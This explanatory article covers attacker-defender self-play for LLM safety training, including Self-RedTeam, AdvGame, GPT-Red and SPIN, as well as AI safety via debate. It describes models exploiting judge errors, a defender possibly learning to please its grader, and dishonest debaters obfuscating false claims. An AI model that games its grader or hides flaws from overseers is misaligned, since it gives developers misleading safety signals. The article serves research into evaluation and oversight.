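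The attacker can exploit grading mistakes too. According to *GPT-Red*, the tool on which the attacker practises also returns feedback from judge models. This feedback helps the attacker improve real attacks, and probably also helps it find attacks that succeed only because the grading is wrong, like the request for a reply in Chinese that broke a rule against pictograms. OpenAI says that all its evaluations contain some ambiguity or errors in the labels or rewards, which can keep any model from a perfect score.

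### Judging answers together or one at a time

Paulus and colleagues tested whether the way they used the judge affected the defender. In AdvGame's usual set-up, the judge sees two answers side by side and gives each a score out of 10. In the alternative, it scores each answer without seeing the other, and a program picks the higher-scoring one. The set-ups therefore differ only in what the judge sees. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions.

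| Judge sees | IFBench (higher is better) | Arena-Hard (higher is better) | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers together | 30.7 | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| One answer at a time | 29.2 | 56.3 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |

Judging the answers separately made the defender less useful and much less safe. HarmBench attacks succeeded three times as often, and WildJailbreak attacks nearly four times as often. Yet the reward on validation prompts, which developers use to monitor training, looked better for both attacker and defender. A developer who used that reward to choose between the two runs would have picked the worse model.

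Paulus and colleagues conclude that single scores are easier to exploit. They also point out that a different judge produced each reward curve, so a higher curve may only mean that its judge gives higher scores. The drop on the outside tests is better evidence that something went wrong, though it doesn't show what. The cause could be exploitation, or it could be that single scores are less informative. If the judge gives both answers an 8, the program can't learn which is better, even if the difference is clear when they are read side by side.

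The same pattern appeared when they replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. Rewards went up, which they took as a possible sign that the defender was exploiting the weaker judge.

When Paulus and colleagues used side-by-side judging with GRPO, which trains on numerical rewards, it improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness, so they used single-answer judging for their main GRPO results. They don't claim that comparisons are always better, and they think a better-designed reward might fix some of the problems with single scores.

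### Did Self-RedTeam learn to fool its judge?

WildGuard rewarded Self-RedTeam's defender during training and also graded some of the final tests. A defender that had learned to give harmful responses that WildGuard misses would look safer in those tests than it was. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think this didn't happen.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B again with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge, but still used WildGuard for testing. The new model beat the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. If the original improvement had come from exploiting WildGuard's quirks, changing the judge should have made the scores worse.

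This is good evidence that the safety gain doesn't come from quirks that only WildGuard has, but it can't reveal mistakes that both classifiers make, such as treating the same harmful advice as acceptable. The new model also answered slightly fewer harmless requests on both tests of over-refusal (97.6% versus 97.9%, and 94.9% versus 96.0%), so part of the safety gain may reflect a stricter judge.

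**Testing with other judges.** A HarmBench classifier graded the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, and GPT-4o graded the multi-turn attacks. All three kinds of attack succeeded less often after training. The drops for PAIR and AutoDAN were substantial, but GPT-4o's verdicts are weaker evidence of improvement because most of the attacks it graded still succeeded.

Liu and colleagues also say that four benchmarks, including DAN and StrongREJECT, use predefined labels rather than a classifier, and that Self-RedTeam improved on all of them. This is the least convincing of their reasons. A predefined label can establish that a prompt is harmful, but something still has to judge whether the model's reply complied with it. According to their appendix, a classifier did this using only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so it would have missed any harmful material after that point. The claim about improvement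 is also slightly wrong, since the ordinary Llama model's score on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

The best evidence comes from a rival team, Paulus and colleagues, who confirmed most of Self-RedTeam's improvement on Qwen with GPT-4o as the grader. The defender is therefore unlikely to have merely learned to fool WildGuard. However, every grader in these comparisons is still a model. Having people read a few hundred answers, without knowing which model wrote them, would be an inexpensive way to check for mistakes that the graders share.

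### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning the blind spots of one judge, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out whatever its grader rewards and providing it.

Ordinary tests can't easily distinguish a defender that avoids harm from one that seeks a grader's approval, because both will refuse to help with a scam if the grader disapproves of scams. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't show which kind a developer has trained. The two may behave differently when they see no sign of a grader, or believe that the grader would prefer the harmful answer.

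Variety in training could make the problem worse, because learning what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick for spotting fake invoices helps only on tasks with invoices. Self-play researchers have good reason to want variety, since it makes a defender robust to new attacks, but it might also teach the defender to aim for whatever the grader rewards.

None of the experiments on Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or GPT-Red described above tests this argument, so grader-pleasing is a plausible risk of these methods rather than a known effect. One test would be to tell a trained defender that its grader approves of harmful answers and see whether it still refuses. The risk does not apply to SPIN, which has no grader in its training loop.

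### The problems self-play could ease

Attacker-defender self-play clearly helps with the cost and speed of labelling. Self-RedTeam starts from 26,000 seeds, and WildGuard gives three labels per exchange, so one run can use as many as 78,000 labels. At $0.10 each, the lowest price for human labels mentioned earlier, these would cost $7,800. Speed is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a run lasts two to four hours and people would have to label prompts and answers as they were generated, fast enough not to hold up the training.

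Adversarial self-play also helps with outdated attack data, because the attacker keeps learning and targets the current defender. No one has to settle a difficult question about values, as long as most people already agree that the behaviour is harmful. For example, nearly everyone would object to an assistant that sent their emails to a stranger.

SPIN addresses the cost problem more narrowly. It lets a developer improve a model further with answers they already have, but someone still has to supply good ones.

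### The problems it leaves

Self-play doesn't determine whose values a model should follow. Researchers adapted WildJailbreak's 13 categories from an earlier list of risks, and AdvGame's instructions rank a deflection above a bare refusal. That preference seems sensible, but another developer might want a short, plain refusal, and AdvGame would train for that instead if someone changed the instructions.

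**Contested cases** are harder still, because the right answer can depend on facts that aren't in the prompt. Paulus and colleagues show an attack in which someone claims to be studying how online shops sell alcohol to minors, and asks which shops do it. Their defender warned that even researching this was legally risky, and offered to suggest other approaches. A journalist and a 15-year-old trying to buy beer could send the same message. A developer has to decide how much to inconvenience the journalist to stop the teenager, and more rounds of self-play will only make the model apply that decision more consistently.

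Majority labels hide some of these disagreements before training starts. If two annotators call an answer harmful and the third doesn't, the dataset records only that it is harmful. The third annotator may have been careless or may have noticed something the others missed, and a model trained on the majority label can't distinguish the two cases.

There are also tasks that people can't judge. A doctor can usually tell whether a summary of a patient's notes is accurate, given enough time. But she may be unable to find a subtle error in a 300-page analysis of a new drug, particularly if the model that wrote it has learned to sound convincing. Replacing her with an automatic judge helps only if there is some reason to trust the judge on that task.

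### Training debaters to help a judge

One line of research uses self-play for this last problem but keeps the human judge. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a person decides who wins. The person may not be able to find a flaw in a long argument unaided, but may well recognise it when the other model points it out.

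Training debaters is self-play in the old sense, since one model can argue both sides and the judge's verdict determines the winner. A debater can win by showing the judge that it is about to make a mistake, whereas the attacker in Self-RedTeam gains nothing by exposing a harmful answer that the judge has wrongly approved.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested the idea in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters argued over the answer to a question about a long story, which they could read and quote. The judge, another language model, saw the arguments and quotations but not the whole story. After the debaters had trained to win, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

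Arnesen and colleagues also trained "consultants", which argue for one answer with no opponent. Unlike training debaters, training consultants didn't make the judge more accurate. This fits the earlier finding that RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it right more often. Persuasive skill seems to help the judge only when the persuader has an opponent.

The four-point improvement is modest, and the experiment made the judge's task hard by hiding a text that a person could have read. The result doesn't show that debate would help people judge work beyond their own abilities. Both debaters can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. For instance, if confident language sways the judge, training will reward both sides for sounding confident.

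Another weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent can't find the bad one in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which one player breaks the claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how stable those estimates are, an honest player can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses. It doesn't show that training would produce such a player.

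Even a perfect debate would help mainly with questions that have a correct answer. A judge could learn from it that a table in the drug analysis was misread, but not how much risk a patient should accept for an extra year of life.
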